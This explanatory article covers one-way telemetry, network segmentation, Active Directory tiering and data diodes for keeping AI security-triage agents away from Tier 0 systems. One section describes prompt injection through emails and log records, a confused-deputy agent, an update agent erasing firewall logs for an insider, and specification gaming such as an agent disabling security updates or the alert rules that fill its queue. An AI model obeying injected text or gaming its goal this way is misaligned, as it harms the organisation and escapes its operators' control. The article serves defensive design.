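# One-way telemetry and network segmentation for keeping AI agents out of the highest-privilege administrative systems

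## AI agents in security monitoring and why they are kept apart from administration

Security monitoring means recording what an organisation's computers do and searching the records for signs of an attack. In larger organisations, a team of analysts called a security operations centre watches a stream of alerts and decides which ones to investigate. Many of these teams now have an AI agent review the alerts first. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that can choose and carry out steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. To judge an alert, the agent often needs records from the systems that control everyone else's access, such as the servers that check passwords. Security staff call these systems Tier 0, and an attacker who takes over one of them can take over nearly everything else. One-way telemetry sends the records out of Tier 0 over a connection that can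 carry nothing back. Network segmentation divides the network into parts, controls the traffic between them, and puts the agent in a part separate from the tools that administrators use.

The use of AI agents in security operations appears to be spreading quickly, though the evidence comes from a vendor's survey. Strike48, a security startup, polled 534 security and IT leaders in the UK, Canada and the US. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* that 74% said they had deployed agents in security operations, up from 36% in May 2026. Such a large rise within months may partly reflect differences in who answered. Only 30% let their agents act with high or full autonomy, and 47% have a human carry out each action or approve it beforehand.

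### From record to alert

Telemetry is the records that systems emit about their own activity. In *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) list the usual sources: Windows and Linux event logs, firewall logs, output from the detection software on each machine, and network flow records, which show which machines exchanged traffic but omit the content. *CSTS* (Rahman, 2026), a proposal for a common telemetry format, adds cloud services and identity providers (services that check a user's identity and confirm it to other systems).

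Security monitoring produces too many events for people to read through. A standard data set in this research, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, holds about 1.65 billion events from 17,684 machines over 58 days, according to *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026). That is roughly 1,600 events per machine per day.

Organisations therefore send their telemetry to a security information and event management (SIEM) system. The glossary entry *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as an application that gathers security data from many system components and presents it through a single interface. The SIEM stores each record in searchable form, compares it with detection rules, and raises an alert when a record or a run of records matches a rule. Most alerts are harmless, because rule writers aim for broad coverage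 and a rule often correctly matches a suspicious pattern produced by legitimate activity. According to Vallabhaneni and colleagues, a typical operations centre receives between 10,000 and 100,000 alerts a day. Cai and colleagues point out that SIEM alerts can also arrive late, and that some attacks trigger none at all.

### One suspicious logon

A fictional company has 4,000 ordinary machines and 40 in Tier 0. At 02:14 a workstation in its accounts department starts logging on to other machines with a help-desk employee's account. The domain controllers, the servers that check passwords on a Windows network, record the account, originating machine, time and outcome of each attempt. Ten seconds later they have 31 records.

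Vallabhaneni and colleagues detect this kind of burst with a rule that raises an alert when one machine makes more than 25 authentications within 10 seconds. They tuned both numbers to catch the attacks in the Los Alamos data while ignoring spikes from scheduled jobs. The company's SIEM applies the same rule and sends the alert to the agent's queue.

The agent does not yet have enough information to tell what caused the burst. It may have come from a misconfigured inventory script or from an attacker with a stolen credential. A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a token or a cryptographic key. Attackers use stolen credentials for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised system to others until they reach something valuable.

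The agent then triages the alert: it gathers evidence and either dismisses the alert or escalates it to a human. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested agents on this task and gave them four kinds of search, all useful here. The agent can fetch other alerts from the same workstation around 02:14, follow the help-desk account through the records of other machines, count how often the workstation has set off this rule before, and look for rare combinations of account and machine. Suppose it finds no earlier burst from the workstation and no earlier use of the help-desk account there, but finds that a remote-administration tool started there four minutes before the burst. It escalates the alert with a written justification that cites the records.

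Designers add checks to these systems. In one built by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, a separately trained program chooses which source to query and cannot reach a verdict without evidence from at least two sources. A language model then writes up the case, another criticises it, and a human must approve any change to the network before it goes ahead. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for the whole cycle, including the approval, so the approver cannot have much time to read the case.

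Dismissal is the riskier verdict, because nobody may look at the alert again. Tsegai and colleagues ran five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to an attack, and even the best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agents tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. The researchers then built a design in which one model must give a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides, with a stricter evidence requirement for dismissal. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to humans.

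All five designs ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may do better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted 96 of 100 alerts correctly and recognised all 50 real attacks. According to Tsegai and colleagues, however, the benchmark used in that test supplies a selected recording of network traffic with each alert, so the agent does not have to work out where to look. The two results are compatible if the hard part of triage is finding the evidence. This matters for an agent that works from a copy of the telemetry, because any gap in the copy will produce the same kind of empty searches that misled the GPT-4.1 agents.

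### The company's network

Most of the decisive records in this case came from Tier 0. Vallabhaneni and colleagues note that a few critical machines, including domain controllers, take part in a very large share of all authentication traffic. An agent with access only to the 4,000 ordinary machines would have to piece the burst together from dozens of separate logs, some on machines the attacker may already control.

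The company therefore sends the records out through a one-way link, whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. A log collector on the Tier 0 side receives telemetry from the 40 machines and passes it to the link, which leads to the agent enclave, a separate network segment that contains the agent and a SIEM with the agent's copy of the telemetry. Records from the ordinary machines reach the enclave by another route. When the agent looks for the help-desk account, it searches the copy in the SIEM, and no part of the search reaches a domain controller.

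The system also needs a way to act on the agent's verdict. In the example, the sensible response is to cut the accounts workstation off from the network, which the agent cannot do itself. It sends a request to an action broker, a service outside the enclave that checks requests and carries them out. The broker accepts only requests from a short fixed list, so whoever writes the list decides how much the agent can affect.

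The arrangement costs money and slows the agent down. A company could instead install the agent on an administrator's workstation with an account that has permission to read everything, and have it running in an afternoon.

### Why the agent does not get an administrator's access

An attacker may steer the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text in the data it reads that is written to be taken as an instruction. This can work because language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text and do not reliably tell them apart. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six national cyber agencies, gives the example of a phishing email with a hidden prompt that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Log records can also carry such text, because outsiders choose some of their contents.

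The resulting harm depends on what the agent is permitted to do. The agencies describe a pattern called the confused deputy, in which a user with few privileges manipulates an agent with many into performing actions the user could not perform directly. These actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal activity, which delays detection. If the company's triage agent held an administrator's credential for the domain controllers, anyone able to insert text into the material it reads might be able to use that credential. An attacker could also steal the credential. Agents prove their identity with secret keys or tokens, and the agencies warn that these can be stolen when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods or share them among several agents.

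The agent may also exceed its task with no attacker involved. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. They call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. A triage agent told to shorten its queue could similarly switch off the rule that fills it, if its permissions allowed that. In 2026, developers including Anthropic, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, and OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems, in some cases because the test environments were misconfigured.

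Filtering suspicious text out of incoming records does not stop an agent from misreading its own goal, and wording the goal carefully gives little protection against an attacker who supplies a new one. Ordinary permissions help somewhat with both dangers, but Anthropic concedes in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold. This is why a physical boundary is useful. If no route leads from the enclave to the domain controllers, the agent cannot reach them, whatever its reason for trying. Some buyers already want an agent's limits enforced technically rather than through instructions; 46% in the Strike48 survey listed this among their requirements for trusting an agent with autonomy.

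### The joint guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The document covers agents of every kind and does not discuss Tier 0 or one-way links, but several of its recommendations match the example company's network fairly closely.

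ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend segmentation, to stop a failure in one part of the network from spreading, and "enclaves with no write access to logs". They illustrate the risk of write access with a scenario in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. In the example company, the agent's account can search the enclave's copy of the logs but not alter it. Even if an agent found a way to alter that copy, the originals on the Tier 0 side would remain intact.

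The agencies also want organisations to separate duties among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them, but they do not describe the roles in detail. The triage agent would most naturally be a Reader and the action broker an Actuator, and the company should resist any proposal to merge the two for convenience.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and it is doubtful that reading Tier 0 logs, as this design requires, is such a task. The logs seldom contain passwords, but they show which accounts administer the domain controllers, which workstations those administrators use and when they log on. An intruder planning lateral movement would otherwise have to discover all this step by step. Rahman, summarising earlier work on telemetry systems, calls enterprise telemetry "strategically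 sensitive", which fits Tier 0 better than any other part of the network. A one-way link does not keep this information inside Tier 0, because its purpose is to carry the logs out.

An AI agent with no network route into Tier 0, the highest-privilege administrative systems, cannot damage those systems by reading their telemetry. It can still dismiss a real attack, but the company can limit that risk by sending the most serious alerts to a human regardless of what the agent concludes.

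What the agencies meant is open to some argument. They warn against broad access but don't ban all access, and in the same document they set approval rules for high-stakes actions, which would be odd if agents could never be involved in them. But they also ask for controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself, so they seem to mean the limit seriously. On the plain wording, a company that lets an agent read Tier 0 logs gives it more access than the agencies advise.

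A company that does so anyway can at least follow their advice to deploy gradually. It can start with telemetry from the 4,000 ordinary machines and add Tier 0 records once it knows how often the agent is wrong, leaving out the fields that triage does not need. It should also protect the enclave as a store of sensitive data, with no open route to the internet. This is hard when the language model runs on an outside provider's servers, because every record the agent reads then leaves the company.

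## Which systems count as the highest-privilege tier

The example company's design depends on which systems it includes in Tier 0. If it leaves out a machine that can control a domain controller, anyone who takes over that machine can bypass the one-way link. Identifying these machines takes some work because many of the tools used to protect and monitor domain controllers, such as backup, antivirus and log collection, can also change them.

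### From three tiers to the enterprise access model

The term comes from a model Microsoft created for Active Directory, its service for storing the accounts on a Windows network and checking their passwords. Knudsen, Shamir and Kohler (2023) point out in *What is Tier Zero* that Active Directory had been in use for 13 years before administrators got concrete guidance on separating access to it.

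The model sorts administrators by what they can control, and UT Austin's *Permission Tier Model* reproduces its original definitions. Tier 0 is control of the organisation's identities, and it includes every account, group or other asset with "direct or indirect administrative control" of Active Directory. Tier 1 is control of servers and business applications. Tier 2 is control of users' workstations and devices, which is typically the help desk's job.

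The main rule in Microsoft's *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* is that a domain administrator, whose account has full control of the directory, must not log on to an ordinary server or workstation, and a server administrator must not log on to a workstation. A machine often keeps the credentials of whoever logs on to it, so without this rule, an attacker who controls a workstation could wait for an administrator to log on and then steal the credentials.

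Some organisations went further and built an Enhanced Security Admin Environment (ESAE), often called a red forest. A forest is a self-contained Active Directory installation made up of one or more domains. ESAE put administrators' accounts in a second, hardened forest. According to Microsoft's *Implement ESAE forests*, those accounts could sign in only to chosen machines in the forest where everyone else worked. ESAE dates from about 2014, according to a vendor's article in The Hacker News.

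Microsoft had stopped recommending ESAE by March 2021, when *Microsoft's Red Forest Is End of Life, What Now?* (Bresman, 2021) described its retirement as recent. Microsoft's *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* explains that the design protected only the administrators of on-premises Active Directory, did not account properly for cloud services, and cost a lot to run. Microsoft now considers ESAE suitable for exceptional cases, such as isolated industrial networks, although the company still runs a similar architecture internally.

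The current scheme is Microsoft's enterprise access model, introduced in 2020, which groups systems into planes by the kind of control they give. In Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture*, Tier 0 becomes the control plane, which covers identity systems, central enforcement of access decisions and some network controls. Tier 1 splits into a management plane, for running IT across the organisation, and a data and workload plane, for the business systems. Tier 2 becomes the general access pathways, the routes people and programs take to use those systems.

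An earlier edition of Microsoft's *Enterprise access model* had pathways only for users and applications. The current edition adds a pathway for agents that act for a user or on their own, and classes it as general access. An agent can still be privileged, because the model describes how agents usually reach business systems, not what every agent can do. In its guidance on privileged access, Microsoft tells organisations to decide for themselves which human and non-human identities count as privileged. A company has to know what a particular agent can control before it can make that decision.

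### The clean source principle

All these models are based on the clean source principle. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* states that this principle requires "all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the object being secured". A system's security dependencies are the things that would compromise it if they were compromised themselves. Microsoft includes anything that controls the system, because an attacker who controls the controller also controls the system.

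Control passes along a chain. If an administrator's account controls a domain controller, and a laptop holds that account's credentials, then the laptop also controls the domain controller, even though no setting mentions the laptop. Knudsen and colleagues call this implicit control. They also count dependencies that would not be enough on their own to give an attacker control. For example, an account that requires both a password and a hardware key still depends on the password, because an attacker who has the password needs only the key.

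Knudsen and colleagues find Microsoft's original definition of Tier 0 confusing because it first refers to "direct control" and then to "direct or indirect" control. They propose defining Tier 0 as "a set of assets in control of enterprise identities and their security dependencies". The two definitions agree on most systems but differ on tools that control people's accounts without controlling the directory itself. In *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*, Loder (2017) considers an identity management system that creates and updates employees' accounts but has rights over only part of the directory. His answer to whether it belongs in Tier 0 is "maybe", because an attacker who took it over could do great damage to those accounts, but the administrators would still control Active Directory and could repair the damage. The definition Knudsen and colleagues propose includes the system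 in Tier 0.

The difference matters for AI agents because resetting a password is a common response to an alert. An agent that can reset every employee's password could log on as any of them. It is safer to treat such an agent as part of Tier 0, even if it could never access a domain controller.

### Finding the members

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, turns the principle into a procedure in *Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0*, its March 2025 guide to recovering from an attack. An organisation starts with its domain controllers, adds everything that can take control of them, then adds everything that can take control of those additions, and repeats until there is nothing left to add.

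In symbols, let S₀ be the starting set of identity systems. Each round produces a larger set:

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ ∪ {A : A controls some B in Sₙ}

The organisation stops when Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ. The final set contains every system and account from which a chain of control, of any length, leads to an identity system. Microsoft warns that control relationships in real networks loop back on each other, but the procedure still always ends because the network is finite and each system or account can join the set only once.

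ANSSI's *Identification du cœur de confiance d'un SI* (July 2026) refines the method and distinguishes two kinds of link between systems. A control path exists where one system legitimately manages another, and an attack path exists where compromising one system would probably lead to compromising another, for instance through an unpatched flaw. Judging whether an attack path exists requires some view of who might attack. When an organisation removes a permission or fixes a flaw, the systems that depended on that path drop out of the set, and the organisation runs the procedure again.

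The result depends on a complete list of links, because one missing link also hides everything behind it. BloodHound, a tool from the security company SpecterOps, reads a directory and draws many of the links automatically. According to SpecterOps's documentation, the commercial edition expands nested groups and then looks for objects with structural control over the members, such as the policies that apply to them. Customers have to add other systems by hand, including management products that can run code on domain controllers, because there is no consistent way to recognise them in every network. Companies often connect AI agents to such products, so the manual additions deserve the most care.

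### The procedure on the company's network

The example company has four domain controllers and begins with those. It asks what can control them and finds, among other things, the console of its endpoint-protection product. This product installs a small program on each machine to watch for attacks, and an operator at the console can use that program to run commands. One console covers all 4,040 machines. The security analysts operate it from ordinary office workstations, and the help desk can install software on those workstations. The company has found this chain:

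help-desk account → analyst's workstation → analyst's console account → endpoint-protection console → domain controller

The stolen help-desk account in the 02:14 alert was therefore four steps away from a domain controller. The chain continues because help-desk employees use ordinary workstations, and the same deployment server manages every ordinary workstation. After a few more rounds, nearly the whole company is in the set. Loder warns of this outcome, in which an organisation discovers that "everything is tier-0" and it has no lower tiers.

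The company has to cut links to get a useful boundary. It buys a second endpoint-protection console only for the privileged machines and gives those machines their own update, backup and software-deployment servers. It also moves their administrators to separate workstations and accounts. ANSSI recommends dedicating tools to Tier 0 in this way. When the company runs the procedure again, the set stops growing at 40 machines.

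| Round | What joins the set | Machines added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Domain controllers (4) | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Hosts (6) and storage (2) for the domain controllers' virtual machines; certificate servers (2); identity synchronisation server (1); update servers (2); backup servers (2); dedicated endpoint-protection console (1); server that manages the log forwarders (1); domain administrators' accounts | 17 | 21 |
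| 2 | Domain administrators' workstations (6); log collector (1); virtualisation management servers (2); accounts that administer the systems from round 1 | 9 | 30 |
| 3 | Workstations of those other administrators (9); server that deploys software to all administrators' workstations (1) | 10 | 40 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 | 40 |

Round 1 includes the certificate server because it can issue a certificate that lets its holder log on as a domain administrator. It also includes the synchronisation server, which copies accounts to the company's cloud directory, because ANSSI notes that in some configurations this server has the right to replicate the data of every user in the domain. Round 4 adds nothing because the domain administrators run the deployment server themselves, using accounts and workstations already in the set.

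The log collector also belongs in Tier 0, even though it doesn't control other systems. Domain administrators log on to it for maintenance, so an attacker who controlled it could capture their credentials. Loder classifies any system where someone uses a Tier 0 credential as Tier 0.

### Privileged access workstations

Fifteen of the 40 machines are privileged access workstations, computers that administrators use only for administration. A workstation holds the credentials of the person logged on, so it controls whatever that person controls. Administrators use a separate machine to keep those credentials away from email and web browsing, which are among the easiest ways to attack a workstation.

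ANSSI requires these workstations to have no internet access and no email. The organisation must own and manage them, encrypt their disks, and update them from the same source as the domain controllers. An administrator may use one physical computer for office work and administration if trusted virtualisation separates the two environments, but it must be impossible to move from the office side to the administrative side. The same restriction applies to remote access. If an administrator connects to a privileged workstation from an office laptop, the workstation's security depends on the laptop, because an attacker on the laptop can use the connection too.

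The accounts need the same separation. Under Loder's strict reading, someone who administers every tier needs four accounts, one for ordinary work and one for each tier. He accepts three as a minimum for those who manage Active Directory. Separate accounts help only if people use them on the right computers. An article by a Microsoft consultant, published by the software vendor Quest, gives the example of a mistake: opening a command window as a domain administrator on an ordinary office computer. Windows treats this as a logon, which exposes the credentials on that computer.

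An AI agent installed on a privileged workstation would break the separation in another way. If the agent can operate the administrator's session, it has the administrator's control. It probably also needs a connection to its model, which the ban on internet access rules out unless the company runs the model inside Tier 0. The quick alternative from the first section, setting up the agent on an administrator's workstation in an afternoon, therefore puts the agent in Tier 0 immediately.

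### Hard cases

A hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines on a physical host. Anyone with enough privileges on it can read a virtual domain controller's disk and memory, so ANSSI places the hypervisor in Tier 0. Loder adds the storage that holds the virtual disks and its administrators. Both make an exception for technology that protects a virtual machine from its own host. Loder names Microsoft's Shielded VMs, and ANSSI now allows for such protection in general terms.

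An attacker in another virtual machine on the same host may also escape into the hypervisor. An organisation that worries about this has to reserve the host for Tier 0 machines, as ANSSI advises. The example company must therefore run the agent enclave on different hardware from the domain controllers. Otherwise the two would share a processor, even if the network link between them were one-way.

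**The backup server** can give an attacker control of a domain controller in two ways. It may send instructions to a backup program running on the domain controller. It also holds a copy of the directory's secrets, and an attacker with an unprotected backup can extract the credentials of every privileged account without touching the live system. ANSSI excludes storage devices from Tier 0 if the backups are encrypted before they are stored. The example company could have each domain controller encrypt its own backups and send them to ordinary storage. That storage would stay outside Tier 0 as long as the decryption keys were kept within Tier 0. UT Austin takes the simpler course of counting its backup server as Tier 0.

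**The endpoint-protection console** is the case most likely to involve an AI agent. Knudsen and colleagues observe that many of these products let analysts run commands on a machine remotely, and that some would make very good remote-control tools for an attacker. If the product is installed on the domain controllers, everyone who can operate the console can also operate them. In its note on domain controllers, ANSSI tells organisations not to install third-party antivirus, endpoint-detection or backup programs on them, and elsewhere it recommends the protection built into Windows. Following this advice removes the console's path to the domain controllers, but the company may lose some of the telemetry detail that the triage agent depends on. The example company keeps the product and pays for a separate console.

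**The server that manages the log forwarders** is easy to overlook because logging sounds passive. A log forwarder is a program that sends a machine's records to a collector. Loder suggests asking whether such a program reports to a console "to receive instructions on what to do". If it does, and it runs with high privileges on a domain controller, the console's operators have a way into the domain controller. Loder applies this test to the programs that SIEM products install and concludes that a SIEM is in Tier 0 if its programs meet both conditions.

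A company can prevent its log collector from commanding the machines that report to it by choosing forwarders that only send. Windows has a built-in forwarding feature, which ANSSI recommends setting up through Group Policy, the mechanism Active Directory uses to configure the machines in a domain. The instructions then come from the domain controllers, which are already in Tier 0. Anyone who can edit the policy also belongs in Tier 0.

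**A log store that only receives data** is outside Tier 0 if systems are classified only by what they can control. The SIEM in the agent enclave is one example, because it accepts records from the one-way link and cannot send anything back. An attacker who took it over would learn a lot about the company's administrators but would gain no control over their systems.

Only receiving data is not quite enough to keep a log store out of Tier 0, since backup storage may also only receive data and still belong there. The company must also check what the records contain. Some programs accept a password as part of the command that starts them, and a log of process starts may then record it. If that password opens a Tier 0 account, the security of Tier 0 depends on the log store and on every system that can search it, including the agent. The company needs to remove such secrets before the records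 leave Tier 0 and change any password that has already leaked.

ANSSI's 2025 guide gives a reason to hesitate before leaving even a clean log store out of Tier 0. It uses the wider term "trusted core" for everything whose compromise would cast suspicion on the whole network, including the components that provide security monitoring. A defender who cannot trust the logs cannot tell which machines an intruder has reached. The example company can fall back on the original records, which stay on the Tier 0 side.

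### An agent that can command Tier 0 belongs to Tier 0

The procedure applies to an AI agent as it does to any other account. Suppose the company lets its triage agent use the dedicated endpoint-protection console to isolate machines quickly. The console can run commands on domain controllers, so the agent is now in Tier 0. This is true even if the company calls the agent an assistant and instructs it to leave domain controllers alone, and even though Microsoft lists agents under general access.

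Everything that controls the agent then has to join the tier as well. This includes the server that runs it, the people who can edit its instructions, the store that holds its keys, and the machines that host its language model. If an outside provider hosts the model, the provider's systems join too, and the company cannot administer them to its own standard. ANSSI similarly warns that the security of a trusted core depends on the systems of any contractor that manages it.

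Prompt injection may enlarge Tier 0 further. The agent reads records from 4,000 ordinary machines, and an attacker on any of them could try to plant an instruction in those records. In ANSSI's terms, this is a possible attack path from each machine to the domain controllers. Whether the path counts depends on how likely the attack is to succeed, which no company can reliably estimate. A company that considers success likely would have to put all 4,000 machines in Tier 0, leaving no boundary between them and the domain controllers. Removing the agent's access to the console is much easier.

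The action broker needs the same test. It can isolate the accounts workstation because it has access to the ordinary console, which covers the 4,000 ordinary machines and none of the 40. It stays outside Tier 0 as long as that remains true. If someone adds a request that acts on a domain controller to the broker's list, the broker becomes part of Tier 0 immediately.

### Cost and incomplete adoption

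The usual objection to tiering is that it is expensive and few organisations finish it. The example company has to buy duplicates of several tools, maintain 15 extra workstations, and persuade each administrator to use several accounts. Microsoft withdrew its general recommendation of ESAE partly because of the complexity and expense.

The adoption figures are poor. According to Microsoft's 2022 Digital Defense Report, as cited by Quest, 98% of customers hit by cyberattacks had no tiered separation of privileges in Active Directory. That figure is four years old and covers only organisations that had suffered an attack, so it doesn't show how common tiering was in general. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) reports that in roughly 95% of the enterprises where the company had deployed its product, the group that contains every ordinary user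 had an attack path to Tier 0. SpecterOps sells a tool for finding such paths and its customers are not a random sample, but even a much lower figure would be bad.

Tier boundaries also weaken after a project is finished. SpecterOps describes customers who introduced tiers with Microsoft's help and later checked the result with BloodHound. They found that many attack paths remained and that small permission changes had weakened boundaries that took more than a year to build.

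Those who recommend tiering mostly accept these facts and argue for doing it in parts. Loder writes that guidance too burdensome to follow has no value, and suggests starting with the few people who administer Active Directory. Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* advises organisations to design for "incremental improvement, not perfection". SpecterOps still considers a tiered model the best course, but argues that an organisation can find and close the paths to Tier 0 without a strict one. SpecterOps has a product that does this, but the argument is reasonable because closing one path helps even if others stay open. Quest's article argues that the enterprise access model has not made tiering unnecessary. Many organisations still rely on Active Directory for most logons, and their cloud directory depends on it.

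A partial boundary gives some protection against an agent, but if every ordinary user has a path to Tier 0, so does an agent with an ordinary user's account. Even if that account has no administrative rights, an attacker who captured it could still work towards a domain controller. The example company cannot be sure that it has found every path, so it gives the agent an account that exists only in the enclave and that no domain controller would recognise.

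## Air gap, one-way link, firewall rule and read-only access: what each guarantees

The example company also has to decide how, if at all, to connect the agent enclave to Tier 0. It can leave an air gap, install a one-way link, write a firewall rule, or give the agent read-only access to the Tier 0 systems. These options fail in different ways, and some fail much more easily than others, though people often call any of them "isolation".

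### What enforces each separation

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two systems. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data move between them only by hand, under human control, as when a person carries a disk across a room. This definition does not mention wireless connections, and *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly" to it. An air gap does not depend on any device working correctly, but it fails when someone plugs in a cable, switches on a wireless adapter or carries in an infected drive.

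TechTarget's *air gapping* uses the term more loosely to include "logical air gaps", which separate systems on the same network through measures such as encryption and permissions. These do not meet Shirey's definition because the systems remain physically connected, and a software flaw could open that connection.

A one-way link uses a data diode, which NIST's *Data Diode* defines as a device that "allows data to travel only in one direction". Most diodes use light. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) notes that builders often remove the transmitter from one side and the receiver from the other, so that a physical law enforces the direction instead of digital logic. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a diode built from about $70 of fibre-optic parts, with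 electrical tape over the receiving side's transmit port. An attacker on the network cannot remove the tape. Data could flow the wrong way only if someone rewired the device in person or installed it backwards.

A firewall blocks traffic that its rules do not allow. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes for Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, calls this software rule set the firewall's greatest strength and its greatest weakness. Anyone with the administrator's password, including an attacker, can change a rule in a minute. Story and den Besten point out that a software flaw could also let an attacker change the rules, and Chan and Zhou add that firewalls are prone to configuration mistakes.

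Even a firewall that works perfectly seldom makes a connection one-way. A typical rule lets Tier 0 open connections to the enclave and blocks connections opened from the enclave. But most log transfers use TCP, which requires the receiver to acknowledge the data, so the firewall must let those replies back into Tier 0. "Outbound only" describes which side may start a connection, and data still travels both ways.

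Read-only access is permission to query a system but not change it. Shirey calls the type of operation a user or program can perform on an object, such as read, write, append or execute, an "access mode", and read-only access grants only the read mode. The server that answers the queries enforces this limit, so every query has to reach the server before the server can check it. The limit fails if an administrator grants too much, if someone adds the agent's account to a group with wider rights, or if the server's software has a flaw.

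NIST uses *unidirectional gateway* to mean a combination of hardware and software. The hardware lets data out of one network and has no physical means of returning any. The software copies databases and imitates servers so that ordinary programs can use the link. A flaw in the software could lose or corrupt records, but it could not send data back into the network.

A software diode is a program that passes data in one direction and discards anything sent in the other, although the hardware it runs on could carry data both ways. Some designs use a microkernel, an operating-system core small enough to verify mathematically. This can make a software diode much safer than an ordinary firewall, but a flaw or a changed setting could still let data flow the wrong way.

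The product names are unreliable. NIST's entry on data diodes gives "unidirectional gateway" as another name, but its separate entry on gateways requires software as well as hardware. Owl Cyber Defense (2020), which sells diodes, claims that a product sold as a unidirectional gateway can be any combination of hardware and software. Waterfall Security's *Data Diodes vs. Unidirectional Gateways Guide* (2025), from a company that sells gateways, says that NIST's definition requires hardware, but concedes that some vendors use the name for software-only products. Each company is criticising its competitors. A buyer can avoid the dispute by asking the vendor which physical part makes return traffic impossible.

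| Separation | What enforces the direction | What would reverse it | What travels into Tier 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No connection exists | A cable, a wireless connection or a drive carried in | Only what people carry in |
| One-way link | Hardware that cannot transmit inward | Physical rewiring or wrong installation | Nothing |
| Unidirectional gateway, as NIST defines it | The same kind of hardware, with added transfer software | Physical rewiring or wrong installation | Nothing |
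| Software diode | A small program on two-way hardware | A software flaw or a changed setting | Nothing, while the program works correctly |
| Firewall rule | A software rule set | A software flaw, a mistake or a stolen password | Replies to outbound connections |
| Read-only access | A permission check on the server | A software flaw or an excessive permission | Every query |

### A one-way link ends the air gap

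Strictly, a system with a one-way link is not air-gapped. It fails both of Shirey's conditions, because the fibre is a physical connection and records cross it without anyone carrying them. The difference matters most for secrecy, because an intruder inside Tier 0 could disguise stolen data as log records and send it out through the link. In an air-gapped system, the intruder would need a person or a drive to carry the data out.

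A one-way link may still protect a system from changes better than an air gap does in practice. Story and den Besten note that air gaps are often impractical because people need to exchange data with the isolated system, and that moving data on USB drives is cumbersome and insecure. Someone who collects logs on a drive has to bring a drive back for the next batch, and that drive may carry malicious software.

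The example company could not air-gap its domain controllers, because they must answer logon requests from 4,000 ordinary machines. The one-way link separates Tier 0 from the enclave but not from the rest of the company.

### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

Two formal models from the 1970s describe secrecy and protection from change separately. The Bell-LaPadula model covers secrecy. It gives each user or program s, and each file or record o, a secrecy level L, and sets two rules:

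- No read up: s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- No write down: s may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

The ban on reading up keeps people from opening files above their clearance. The ban on writing down stops a malicious program running under a cleared person's account from copying a secret into a file that anyone can read.

The Biba model covers integrity, meaning protection from changes by less trustworthy sources. It gives everything an integrity level I and reverses the comparisons:

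- No read down: s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o).
- No write up: s may write to o only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

Biba restricts reading because a trustworthy program that acts on bad input can do as much damage as one that an attacker has altered.

A data diode can enforce either model, depending on the direction in which it is installed. Story and den Besten describe both uses. Military and intelligence agencies use diodes to let data flow only from a less secret network to a more secret one, so that secrets cannot leave even if an attacker compromises the more secret network. Operators in safety-critical industries such as nuclear power use them to protect integrity, by letting data out of the protected network and nothing in.

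The example company's link sends data in the same direction as the nuclear plant's. Tier 0 has high integrity, while the enclave has low integrity because the agent reads text that attackers may have written. Biba allows the Tier 0 log collector to send records to the enclave, since a high-integrity program can write to a low-integrity store. Biba forbids the agent from writing up to a domain controller, and the hardware prevents it from doing so.

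The result for secrecy is different. The company has good reason to treat Tier 0 logs as secret because they reveal a lot about its administrators. If the enclave has a lower secrecy level than the logs, every record sent there is a write-down. Kang and Moskowitz write in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993) that sending information from a high level to a low one "grossly violates" Bell-LaPadula.

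If the company ranked Tier 0 above the enclave for both integrity and confidentiality, Biba would allow only outward flow and Bell-LaPadula only inward flow, so no data could move between them, which would amount to an air gap. Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, begin with physical isolation as the simplest way to stop unauthorised data exchange, then set it aside because "We would like some data".

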